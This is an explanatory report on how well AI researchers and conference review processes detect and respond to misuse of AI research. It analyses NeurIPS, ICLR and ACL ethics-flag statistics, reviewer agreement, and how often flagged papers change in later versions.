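# Can a Research Community Monitor the Misuse of Its Own Work?

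## What does it mean for researchers to monitor misuse of their own work?

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) produces methods, datasets, code and trained models that people outside the original team can use. Misuse is the use of any of these for a harmful purpose, whether by outsiders or by the researchers themselves. Much of the work at issue is dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, has both kinds of use. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, concerns algorithms such as facial recognition, which tag people in social media photos and could also help governments with repressive surveillance.

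Many thousands of people in universities, companies and governments do AI research. No single body tracks how it is used, so some of the monitoring falls to the researchers. Monitoring misuse means trying to notice harmful projects and get them stopped. Researchers mostly do this without legal powers and in time left over from other work.

### How the work spreads

AI research is usually available in several forms. The paper explains the method. Researchers often post it as a free preprint before other specialists have reviewed it, then submit it to a journal or conference for peer review. Many teams also release their code, and some release the dataset, which is the images, text or recordings they used to train or test their system. An open-weight model gives the most access, because anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then run and alter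 the model without asking permission.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports about 258,000 English-language AI papers and books published in 2024, and about 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. Most of those projects are personal experiments, and only about 207,000 had ten or more "stars" from other users. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known public library of models and datasets, counted more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 datasets. About half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each, so a harmful one could go unexamined for a long time.

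People who release a model learn very little about who uses it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely developers adopt open models, relies mainly on public counts of downloads and of derivatives, which are models made by training an existing one further. These counts measure popularity but don't identify the users or their purposes. Constellation Research (2026) quoted a Hugging Face figure of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba is unlikely to be keeping track of them. A company that runs a model only on its own servers, by contrast, can monitor what its customers do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such monitoring among the ways to identify malicious users.

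Authors who discover a misuse often can't take the work back. *HABIT* (2026), which presents a video dataset for training robots, promises to delete a participant's recordings from every copy its makers control within fourteen business days of a request, but its consent form warns that copies already downloaded "cannot be recalled". A dataset can therefore stay in use long after its makers take it down. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) described how MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity faces, remained online in altered forms after its retraction. During the pandemic, people added masks to faces in such collections to improve facial recognition. More than four years after that report, *How Private is Private?* (2026), a paper on disguising faces in images, still used a dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that people frequently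 redistribute "unavailable" face datasets, even though leading computer vision conferences now caution against using retracted data.

Papers are no easier to withdraw from use. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. But journals retract papers for many reasons besides misuse, and some of the later citations may be warnings. The study could not rule this out because its attempt to sort the citations by purpose failed its own accuracy check.

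### From seeing to acting

For researchers to stop a harmful project, someone has to see it, recognise the harm and report it. Whoever receives the report has to believe it, and then someone with power over the project has to act.

These five steps form a chain, so monitoring works only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If four steps never fail and the other works one time in twenty, the chain works one time in twenty. The chain cannot be more reliable than its weakest step, and improving a step that already works well barely helps.

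Misuse is hard to spot partly because there are so many papers to check. The main preprint server's computer science listing, *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026), has 10,471 entries, or nearly 340 a day. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

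Recognising misuse is hard because the people who know a project best have reasons to think well of it. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analysed all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% in effect opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable", as did a quarter of those in the theory category, though the conference had allowed this for very theoretical work. The average statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, but this lean towards the positive is what one would expect from people describing their own work to the reviewers who decide whether to accept it.

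Researchers who recognise a danger may still do nothing about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers about AI agents that carry out hacking attacks, a field with obvious potential for harm. In 31 of them (57%), the researchers acknowledged the dual use, but 48% of those 31 papers contained no countermeasure, not even general advice to defenders. The true share of teams that took no precautions may be somewhat lower, since some may have withheld their code for safety reasons without saying so.

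A report also has to convince its recipient, and a vague concern raised by one person is easy to dismiss. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines 25 complete review histories of papers in which a reviewer had raised an ethical concern. In most of them, only one of the three to five reviewers raised it while the others discussed technical matters, and several authors replied that the complaint only reflected differing conventions between disciplines.

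The last step is action, and what people can do depends on what they control. A peer reviewer controls a score. Nishi and colleagues explain that authors have a strong incentive to make concessions while the reviewer can still change that score, but that the reviewer loses this influence once the paper is rejected. The authors can then submit it to another conference, where the new reviewers may never learn of the concern.

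Sometimes researchers detect a problem, agree that it is harmful, and act on it. LAION-5B was a public collection of links to 5 billion images with captions. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that LAION-5B's developers took it down in December 2023, after a researcher named Thiel found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a new version in August 2024 without the links to the detected material. The data was public, so Thiel could inspect it. Nobody could argue that the material was harmless, and the developers controlled the download page. Conditions are rarely that favourable. Even then the remedy came late, because other people had already trained influential models on the original collection.

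### Published, internal and secret projects

How far the chain can run depends heavily on how visible the project is, and three kinds of project need separate treatment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which examines how governments could enforce a future ban on some AI research, similarly divides potential violators into covert state projects, established organisations known to the authorities, and rogue academics or small groups.

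Coda Story, a news outlet, reported that a Wiley journal had published a paper on facial recognition of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. One co-author was an associate professor at Curtin University in Australia. The university announced a review of its research approval procedures after journalists revealed the academic's role in developing AI techniques to identify ethnic minorities. The paper was publicly available and had passed the journal's editors, but nobody with the standing to make the university respond had recognised a problem until reporters did.

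Work inside a known organisation is different because outsiders know it is happening but cannot examine it, as when OpenAI trains a new flagship model. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that for several of the largest systems OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the size of the dataset or the length of training. A university researcher can test the finished model, but only staff and people the company lets in can see how the company made it or what else it tried.

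In a secret project, the organisers hide the project's existence from regulators and the wider research community. Scher uses the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs, to illustrate what a covert state effort in AI might look like. An AI version could be far smaller. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes much more hardware, which makes the later stages easier to detect.

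### The mechanisms, and three tests for them

Researchers can intervene in several ways. A peer reviewer who suspects ethical problems in a paper can raise an ethics flag, and the conference can then order an ethics review, a second reading by people with knowledge of ethics, law or social harm. Conferences can also set rules for every author. In 2021, for example, NeurIPS replaced its impact statements with a checklist on which authors state whether they have discussed possible negative effects. Outsiders can search the public record, as Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues did when they examined more than 19,000 computer vision papers and 23,000 patents for links to surveillance (summarised in Nature Asia, 2025). Groups of researchers can sign open letters against a project or boycott an institution. A whistleblower, usually an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on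 it, can reveal information that outsiders could not find.

These mechanisms cover different work. Conferences accounted for 23.8% of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, so even perfect conference review would miss about three quarters of published work and all work that is never submitted.

Three tests help to compare monitoring mechanisms: coverage, false alarms and retaliation. Coverage is the share of all harmful projects that a mechanism detects. A false alarm is a report or flag about a project that turns out to raise no serious concern. Retaliation is punishing someone for reporting, for instance through dismissal, lost pay, legal threats or exclusion from the field.

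Imagine a field with 100 projects, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of projects that really are harmful before anyone has looked, is 10%. Reviewers flag 12 projects. On closer inspection 4 of those are harmful and 8 are fine. Coverage is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and 8 of the 12 flags are false alarms. The reviewers could reach full coverage tomorrow by flagging all 100 projects, at the price of 90 false alarms, and they could avoid false alarms altogether by flagging nothing. Either number means little without the other. (When harmful projects are much rarer than one in ten, false alarms multiply quickly.)

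The example assumes that 10 projects are known to be harmful, but in real life nobody knows the total. Investigators can check the 12 flagged projects and count the false alarms, but they can't count the 6 harmful projects that nobody flagged. Real figures for coverage are therefore mostly guesses. When a mechanism finds little misuse, there may be little to find, or it may be missing nearly all of it.

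Retaliation can't be added to the same calculation, but it changes the other two numbers over time. If one of the people behind those 12 flags loses a job over it, others will keep quiet next year, which will prevent some correct flags as well as some mistaken ones.

### Two expectations

Some people think specialists are the best monitors available, because they read the papers anyway and understand what a method makes possible, often before anyone has built a product on it. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to the most advanced AI at tens of thousands, small enough that unusual hiring or a sudden silence might attract notice. Much of the evidence is also public. The Spectator Australia described a report, based on a search of tens of thousands of publications, grant records and institutional documents, which found that Harvard, Princeton and MIT were collaborating with a Chinese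 laboratory in research areas with uses in tracking and surveillance. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency systematically analyses open scientific literature when it checks that states keep their commitments, and Scher thinks the practice would carry over cleanly to public AI research.

The opposing view is that volunteers without access or authority can't police people determined to misuse research. Researchers can't enter a building, demand documents or read a company's internal messages. They also depend on the people they would have to accuse, who may be employers, funders or future reviewers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a proposal to let institutions veto harmful uses of their research, states that the major AI conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risks, and that checking whether licensees obey restrictions takes institutional capacity.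 The first claim is a little strong, given that flags and checklists exist, but "systematically" is probably fair. Someone who means harm can also avoid conference checks by not submitting their work.

That last point is strong against outsiders, and the hopeful side has no good reply to it about secret projects. But it assumes that the researchers are outsiders. A secret project needs specialists too, and they have the access needed to monitor it. Scher ranks whistleblowers, together with intelligence gathering, as likely the most effective means of detecting covert projects. That advantage may not last, because Scher also expects AI systems to take over a large share of AI research, and a project run mostly by AI would have few people who could report it.

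## How well do conference reviewers spot worrying papers?

Conference reviewers read papers that nobody has complained about, so they may notice a harmful project before anyone else is looking for it. The best evidence on how often they do comes from NeurIPS. Its organisers have published figures on ethics review for several years, and in 2021 they had two separate groups of reviewers read the same 882 papers.

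### From the checkbox to the chairs

NeurIPS piloted ethics review in 2020 and expanded it the next year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. Nearly every submission had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the review form, which required reviewers to answer yes or no on whether the paper needed ethics review. Those who answered "yes" could select the relevant expertise from a list and describe the concern in an optional text box. Area chairs could also flag papers.

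The organisers had recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many of them from outside machine learning. An algorithm assigned two to each flagged paper, matching their expertise to the concern and giving each person four or five papers. The ethics reviewers joined each paper's ordinary reviewers and could question its authors. Authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%).

Ethics reviewers often recommended only that the authors discuss the problem in the paper. Sometimes they wanted more, such as a different dataset or limits on who could download the code. The most serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and the program chairs, who run the conference's reviewing. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make specific changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have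 made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

The chairs called ethics reviews "educational, not prohibitive" and wrote that they did not want to police submissions, so the single rejection among 9,122 submissions does not mean the reviews failed at their aim. The chairs made every flagged paper eligible for ethics review, even one with no chance of acceptance on technical grounds, so that its authors could learn something. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, saved effort in 2023 by giving priority for ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. That is a sensible way to protect a conference's own programme but a worse way to monitor misuse, since authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere.

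The rules for 2026 are stricter. The main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) lists eight kinds of major concern that a reviewer can tick, including safety and security, deception and harassment, and human rights (including surveillance). The conference refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. If a paper breaks its Code of Ethics, the conference can revoke publication and inform the authors' institutions. Ethics reviewers still cannot reject a paper, though the program chairs can in extreme cases. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) still describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive.

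Under the handbook, reviewers who are sure of a major problem should now take it straight to the area chair and request ethics review only when they want an expert's opinion. The handbook's examples of clear cases include a paper on deadlier autonomous weapons. The change saves the experts' time, but if reviewers follow the instructions, a count of ethics reviews in 2026 would leave out the most blatant papers.

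### What the flags were about

Reviewers flagged 265 papers in 2021, or 2.9% of submissions. Only 8 of those papers (3%) had flags from more than one reviewer, so typically at least two other specialists reviewed a flagged paper and did not flag it.

The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. For 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue, and in 58% of those cases neither saw one. So both reviewers saw an issue in 39% of the papers, neither did in 35%, and they split over the remaining 26%. They agreed about three quarters of the time. Two people ticking boxes at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed about half the time, so the reviewers did share some idea of what counts as a problem.

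The form may have caused some of the disagreement. For 82% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one ethics reviewer ticked a box indicating that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. But for 35%, neither reviewer saw an issue, so at least 17% of the papers must be in both groups. Apparently some reviewers reported that a paper had no ethical issue and also that its authors had failed to acknowledge it.

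The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023), and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the conference's fact sheets. The totals from 2022 to 2024 include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). The 2021 and 2025 rows cover submissions to the main track.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
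| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | not given | not given | 641 |

The documents for 2026 cover the rules but contain no results. Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flags at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

Reviewers flag dataset papers far more often than others. In 2022 they flagged 25.1% of submissions to the datasets track and 3.5% of those to the main track. In 2023 the rates fell to 11.0% and 3.2%. The 2023 ethics chairs took the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, which may be true. But flag rates also depend on how readily reviewers tick the box. The overall rate rose to its highest level yet in 2024, and it seems unlikely that researchers became more careful in 2023 and then much more careless a year later.

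Even the basic counts are uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives 419 flagged papers in the main track (4.0% of that track's papers) and 81 in the datasets track (18%). The 2023 post, in a table headed "preliminary", gives 362 (3.5%) and 112 (25%) for the same year. Late flags can't explain the difference, because the main-track count went down while the datasets count went up.

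Most flags have little to do with misuse. The category closest to misuse is "inappropriate potential applications and impact", which includes human rights concerns. The counts below are for the main track, and a paper can appear in several rows.

| Area of concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
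| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Breach of the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 |
| "I don't know" or no area chosen | – | 118 | – |
| All flagged papers | 265 | 362 | 395 |

Harmful applications thus account for between 13% and 20% of flagged papers. (The 2023 post gives 21.0% for that year, but that figure seems to have been calculated with the 2022 total.) The 76 papers in 2023 were 0.6% of the 12,345 submitted to the main track. Some privacy flags surely concern surveillance, so the true share is higher but still small.

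Discrimination flags rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023, but the real increase in concern was probably smaller. In 2022, reviewers could flag a paper without choosing an area, or could answer "I don't know", and they did one or the other 118 times. In 2023, they had to choose at least one area, so many of the new discrimination flags could be vague worries that reviewers would previously have left uncategorized.

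### Mistaken flags

The 2022 chairs read all 115 main-track papers that, by their count, had a flag but no stated area, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. In the datasets track, the flags on 50 of the 81 flagged papers were false alarms. The chairs confirmed issues in the other 31: 2 minor, 25 serious, and 4 severe enough for them to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

Some reviewers use the ethics flag for general complaints. Bengio and colleagues found that reviewers had flagged papers they didn't like, for instance because the results were badly presented. Others had flagged plagiarism, which was a matter for the program chairs, though the form had listed it as an ethical issue. In 2021 the conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. That gap amounts to about 25 fewer acceptances among the 265 flagged papers, but the chairs rejected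 only one on ethical grounds. Either reviewers tend to flag weak papers, or a flag makes them judge the rest of the paper more harshly.

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main conferences on language technology, has had the same problem. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, report that a "huge majority" of flags came with no justification. Reviewers had left the field empty or typed "N/A", "None" or even "No ethical concerns". Many others flagged papers for lacking an optional section on ethical considerations or for a badly completed checklist. Still others had found a clear copyright or consent problem that they could have asked the authors to fix without involving an ethics reviewer.

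Alikhani and Prabhakaran also list topics that reviewers wrongly treat as sufficient grounds for a flag. These include any use of data, paid human annotators, sensitive subjects such as misinformation, high-stakes fields such as medicine or law, and research about ethics. Reviewers should instead consider how the researchers handled the topic. For example, a hate speech dataset may need ethics review if reading it could traumatise the people who labelled it, but not merely because it contains hate speech.

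This advice probably reduces false alarms, but it may also lead reviewers to miss worrying papers. The guidelines say that potentially dual-use content alone does not require full review, and they define a substantial issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. A reviewer who applies that definition literally will pass a harmful kind of project once it becomes common in the field.

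Experts waste less time when someone sorts the flagged papers before they review them. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs of that year's ACL conference report that reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which the chairs judged 75 to need a full ethics review. The reported results cover 56 papers: 1 had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major ones, and the committee recommended rejecting 4. The chairs' selection was accurate in that almost every paper with a reported result had a problem. But they were mostly choosing among papers that someone had already flagged, and better sorting can't find a paper that no reviewer flagged.

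### Two committees, the same papers

The 2021 consistency experiment offers a rare way to estimate how many worrying papers reviewers miss. Beygelzimer and colleagues, that year's program chairs, picked 10% of submissions at random and assigned two copies of each to different reviewers and area chairs. Neither committee knew the other existed. After early withdrawals and disqualifications, 882 papers remained.

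The main purpose was to measure how arbitrary acceptance decisions are. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers, and one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers also flagged papers for ethics concerns, as usual. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both.

Biologists use this kind of overlap to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, then the first catch probably took about a tenth of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and the estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of animals in both. For the flagged papers that gives:

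23 × 22 / 3 ≈ 169

On this estimate, the 882 papers included about 169 (19%) that a committee might well have flagged. Each set of committees flagged about 13% of those. Together they flagged 42 different papers, a quarter of the 169, and both missed the other 127 or so.

The two sets of flags overlapped more than chance would predict. If each set of reviewers had flagged its papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 of a paper, and an overlap of three or more would have occurred only about 2% of the time. Reviewers were about as bad at agreeing on the very best papers. The same committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's two top honours, and again agreed on only 3.

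The estimate depends on an overlap of only three papers. It would have been 253 with an overlap of two and 101 with an overlap of five. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the total between roughly 60 and 800 papers.

The method also assumes that every flag marks a real concern, but many of these flags were mistakes. If a reviewer flags a paper for an irrelevant reason, such as poor graphs, the other committee probably won't flag it. Such flags lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap, which inflates the estimated total. The ethics reviewers' verdicts allow a rough correction. Suppose that all three shared papers were real concerns. If 35% of each list was false, which is the share in which neither ethics reviewer saw an issue, the lists shrink to about 15 and 14 papers, the estimated total falls to about 70, and each set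 of committees found about a fifth of it. If only the 39% of flags that both ethics reviewers supported were real, the lists shrink to about 9 each, the total is about 26, and each set found about a third.

Unequal visibility has the opposite effect. Capture-recapture assumes that every paper is equally easy to spot, but some are obviously troubling while others look like routine mathematics. Both committees will tend to flag the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap and makes coverage look better than it is. In the extreme case, the three shared papers were so blatant that anyone would have flagged them. The other 20 and 19 papers, each flagged by only one committee, would then have no overlap, and the number of less obvious papers could be almost anything. The estimate also leaves out any paper whose danger no reviewer would recognise.

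A reasonable guess is that a NeurIPS committee in 2021 flagged between an eighth and a third of the papers that deserved it, and a smaller share of those that looked harmless. This estimate covers ethical problems of every kind, and the experiment is far too small to give a separate figure for misuse.

### Why reviewers miss things

Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for words linked to known problems. They found papers that should have had ethics review but that no reviewer had flagged. Some used withdrawn datasets, and others were about surveillance or generating realistic faces and voices. Bengio and colleagues recommended running such searches systematically and early, so that papers would reach ethics reviewers even if no one flagged them. The 2022 organisers searched again, with terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", and again found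 papers with clear ethical issues that reviewers had let through.

Neither team published how many papers its search found, so the results can't confirm the capture-recapture estimate. They do show that reviewers missed obvious cases as well as subtle ones, since keywords such as "surveillance" were enough to find some of them. However, the 2022 organisers chose search terms for topics that had needed extra scrutiny in earlier years, so they would have had no keyword for a new kind of misuse.

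Reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag is a more likely cause of the shortfall than fear of retaliation. Bengio and colleagues called this uncertainty the biggest challenge they faced. Fear can't explain much of it, because NeurIPS keeps reviewers' names secret even when it publishes their reviews. Ticking a box also takes only a second. Conference review is therefore safer and easier than almost any other way of raising a concern.

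Reviewers may also miss worrying papers because they aren't thinking about ethics. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers in computer security, a field whose leading conferences have set up their own ethics committees. Some interviewees worried that technically minded reviewers overlook ethics, so the committee never sees the paper. One had seen a paper appear at a leading conference after another had rejected it on ethical grounds. Another said the worst problems come from authors who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Such authors are unlikely to write anything that would alert a reviewer.

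Reviewers depend heavily on what authors write. One security researcher, quoted in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), doubted that a reviewer can tell whether a team did its research ethically, as opposed to whether "they address the ethics issues in their write-up". Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 struggled to judge authors' reflections without reading the whole paper. The organisers had not expected them to need to, and the reviewers had little time.

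Growth probably makes worrying papers harder to spot. The NeurIPS program chairs wrote that in 2025 they had to appoint more first-time area chairs, and that the existing reviewers may lack the background for some of the newer topics. Area chairs and reviewers have to notice a problem before any ethics reviewer gets involved. But growth doesn't necessarily make a conference less reliable. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that acceptance decisions were no more arbitrary in 2021 than in a similar experiment in 2014, although submissions had increased more than fivefold.

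One of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed suggested that ethics committees also examine a random sample of papers. This would catch a few extra cases and let organisers calculate coverage instead of guessing at it. For example, if ethics reviewers read 200 unflagged papers chosen at random and found problems in 30, the organisers would know that about 15% of unflagged papers had problems. In 2021 about 200 papers received two ethics reviews, so the extra work would be roughly one more round of that size. With 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, NeurIPS could probably have managed it.

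### What never reaches a reviewer

Even an attentive reviewer sees only part of a project. NeurIPS encourages but doesn't require authors to submit their code and data, and reviewers need not read the supplementary material. They judge a main text of at most nine pages, usually after the experiments are finished. By then the paper may already be public, because the rules allow authors to post a preprint at any time.

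Reviewers also don't know whose work they are reading. NeurIPS hides authors' names and forbids reviewers from looking for them, and authors disclose their funding only in the final version of an accepted paper. These rules help reviewers judge science fairly, but they also remove some of the most useful evidence for spotting misuse. A method for recognising people by the way they walk looks the same in a paper whether a hospital or a supplier to the secret police developed it.

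Only about a quarter of AI publications go through conferences. If worrying papers were spread evenly across the literature, and reviewers at every conference were as watchful as those at NeurIPS in 2021, they would flag between 3% and 8% of all worrying papers. The real figure may well be lower, since researchers who expect objections can choose a venue where reviewers don't look for problems.

That calculation leaves out companies' internal work and secret projects, which conference reviewers never see. For example, a company that adapts a published method into a product for tracking protesters has no reason to write a paper about it.

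## What changes after a paper is flagged?

An ethics flag helps prevent misuse only if the authors change something in response. The best evidence on whether they do is a September 2026 study by Nishi and colleagues, who followed flagged papers from one submission to the next. Most authors had changed only the wording or nothing at all.

### Following papers to their next version

The team chose ICLR because it publishes every submission with its reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML (another large machine-learning conference) release rejected papers only if the authors agree. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of the papers, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

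The team then looked for later public versions of those 1,857 papers. Authors often change the title, the abstract or even the list of coauthors between conferences, so searching by title wasn't enough. The team queried OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, with variants of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity and kept the 601 best matches. They then read each pair and confirmed that 446 of the pairs came from the same project.

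For each pair of versions, the researchers located the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts and assigned the case to one of five categories. "Procedures" covers matters such as consent, oversight and access to data. "Methods" covers the data, models, evaluations and experimental design. "Wording" includes new paragraphs about limitations and more modest claims.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
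|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |
| Total | 446 | 100% |

Seventy-six papers (17%) changed in substance. Some authors removed identifying details or changed who could access the data. Others added safety evaluations, or obtained consent or the approval of an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects.

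The study's biggest weakness is that it can't detect abandoned projects. The 446 papers are 24% of the 1,857, and nobody knows what happened to the other 1,411. Some authors may have dropped a project because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect a reviewer could have. Others may have given up for technical reasons, still be revising, or have published a version that the search missed. The share of flags that had a real effect could be anywhere from 4%, if all 1,411 projects carried on unchanged, to 80%, if flags ended all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data can't narrow the range much.

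Many flags are also mistaken, and an author who ignores a mistaken flag has done nothing wrong. At NeurIPS in 2021, neither ethics reviewer saw an issue in 35% of flagged cases. If ICLR's flags were about as reliable, about 156 of the 446 flagged papers had nothing to fix. The 76 papers that changed would then be 26% of the remaining 290, assuming all the changes addressed real concerns.

However, some of the 76 probably had little to do with the flag, because researchers often add evaluations between versions anyway. The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, and it covers only one conference.

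### Why concessions disappear

Reviewers have no power over authors after the decision. In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded some points, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer had raised the concern, so there was a fair chance that nobody on the next panel would raise it.

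The one reviewer who flags a paper may still support it. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who hadn't flagged it gave it a 4 or 5. Once the paper was rejected on technical grounds, the reviewer who had raised the ethical concerns had no further say.

The team invited 25 authors to interviews, and three agreed. One called the new version "mostly similar" to the old and said that the revisions mainly added tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third interviewee's team had made much larger changes, cutting the part that reviewers disliked and recruiting 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling, but this author also thought the central criticism was about presentation. Three volunteers can't represent a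 field, but their accounts are consistent with the larger sample.

Older figures from NeurIPS suggest the same thing. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) studied 96 ethics reviews from 2021, mostly of accepted papers. Authors had answered 56 of them (58%), and every answer showed some openness to the suggestions. Bengio and colleagues counted 140 answers to all 452 ethics reviews that year, so the other 356 reviews, all of papers the conference didn't accept, received 84 answers (24%). Authors could see their technical scores before the ethics reviews arrived, so those with poor scores probably saw little point in replying.

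In 64 of the 96 reviews, the ethics reviewers recommended adding text to the paper, and in 6 they recommended removing some. In about a quarter of the reviews, they suggested steps to reduce harm. NeurIPS checked that authors had made the changes only when it had accepted a paper conditionally. Otherwise, it relied on their word.

Even a sincere revision may come too late if the authors have already posted a preprint, since anyone who wants to misuse the method can find it there.

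### Formal sanctions

Conferences can impose conditions on a flagged paper or reject it. NeurIPS did one or the other on ethical grounds for roughly one submission in a thousand in each of the first two years of its ethics review.

In the 2020 pilot, ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers qualified. The conference rejected 4 and accepted 7 on condition that the authors revise their discussion of impacts or remove problematic datasets. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer science blog, raised a fair worry about the four rejections. Its author couldn't tell from outside what criteria the chairs had used, and saw a fine line between punishing unethical conduct and rejecting a paper because one dislikes its question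 or result.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2021 the NeurIPS main track conditionally accepted eight flagged papers and rejected one, while the separate datasets track rejected one of its ten flagged papers partly for ethical reasons. For 2023, NeurIPS published the number of flags but not the number of rejections.

Language-technology conferences have used similar powers. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the conference accepted seven papers conditionally and later rejected one of them. Most of the conditions concerned IRB procedures and whether the authors had followed the terms of service of the websites their data came from.

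The 2024 figures from ACL show how authors can avoid a sanction. Under its system, authors first get reviews from a shared pool and then decide whether to "commit" the paper to a particular conference. Of the four papers that the ethics committee wanted to reject, only one reached ACL, which rejected it. Authors committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues and only 7 of the 26 with serious ones. ACL accepted three of those seven. The authors of the other 19 may have repaired their papers, dropped them or sent them elsewhere. (Papers with serious ethical problems may also have had worse technical reviews, which would be reason enough not to commit them.)

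Rejection can also come too late to prevent harm. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 paper on internet censorship for which researchers used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites were accessible. After long debate, the committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy.

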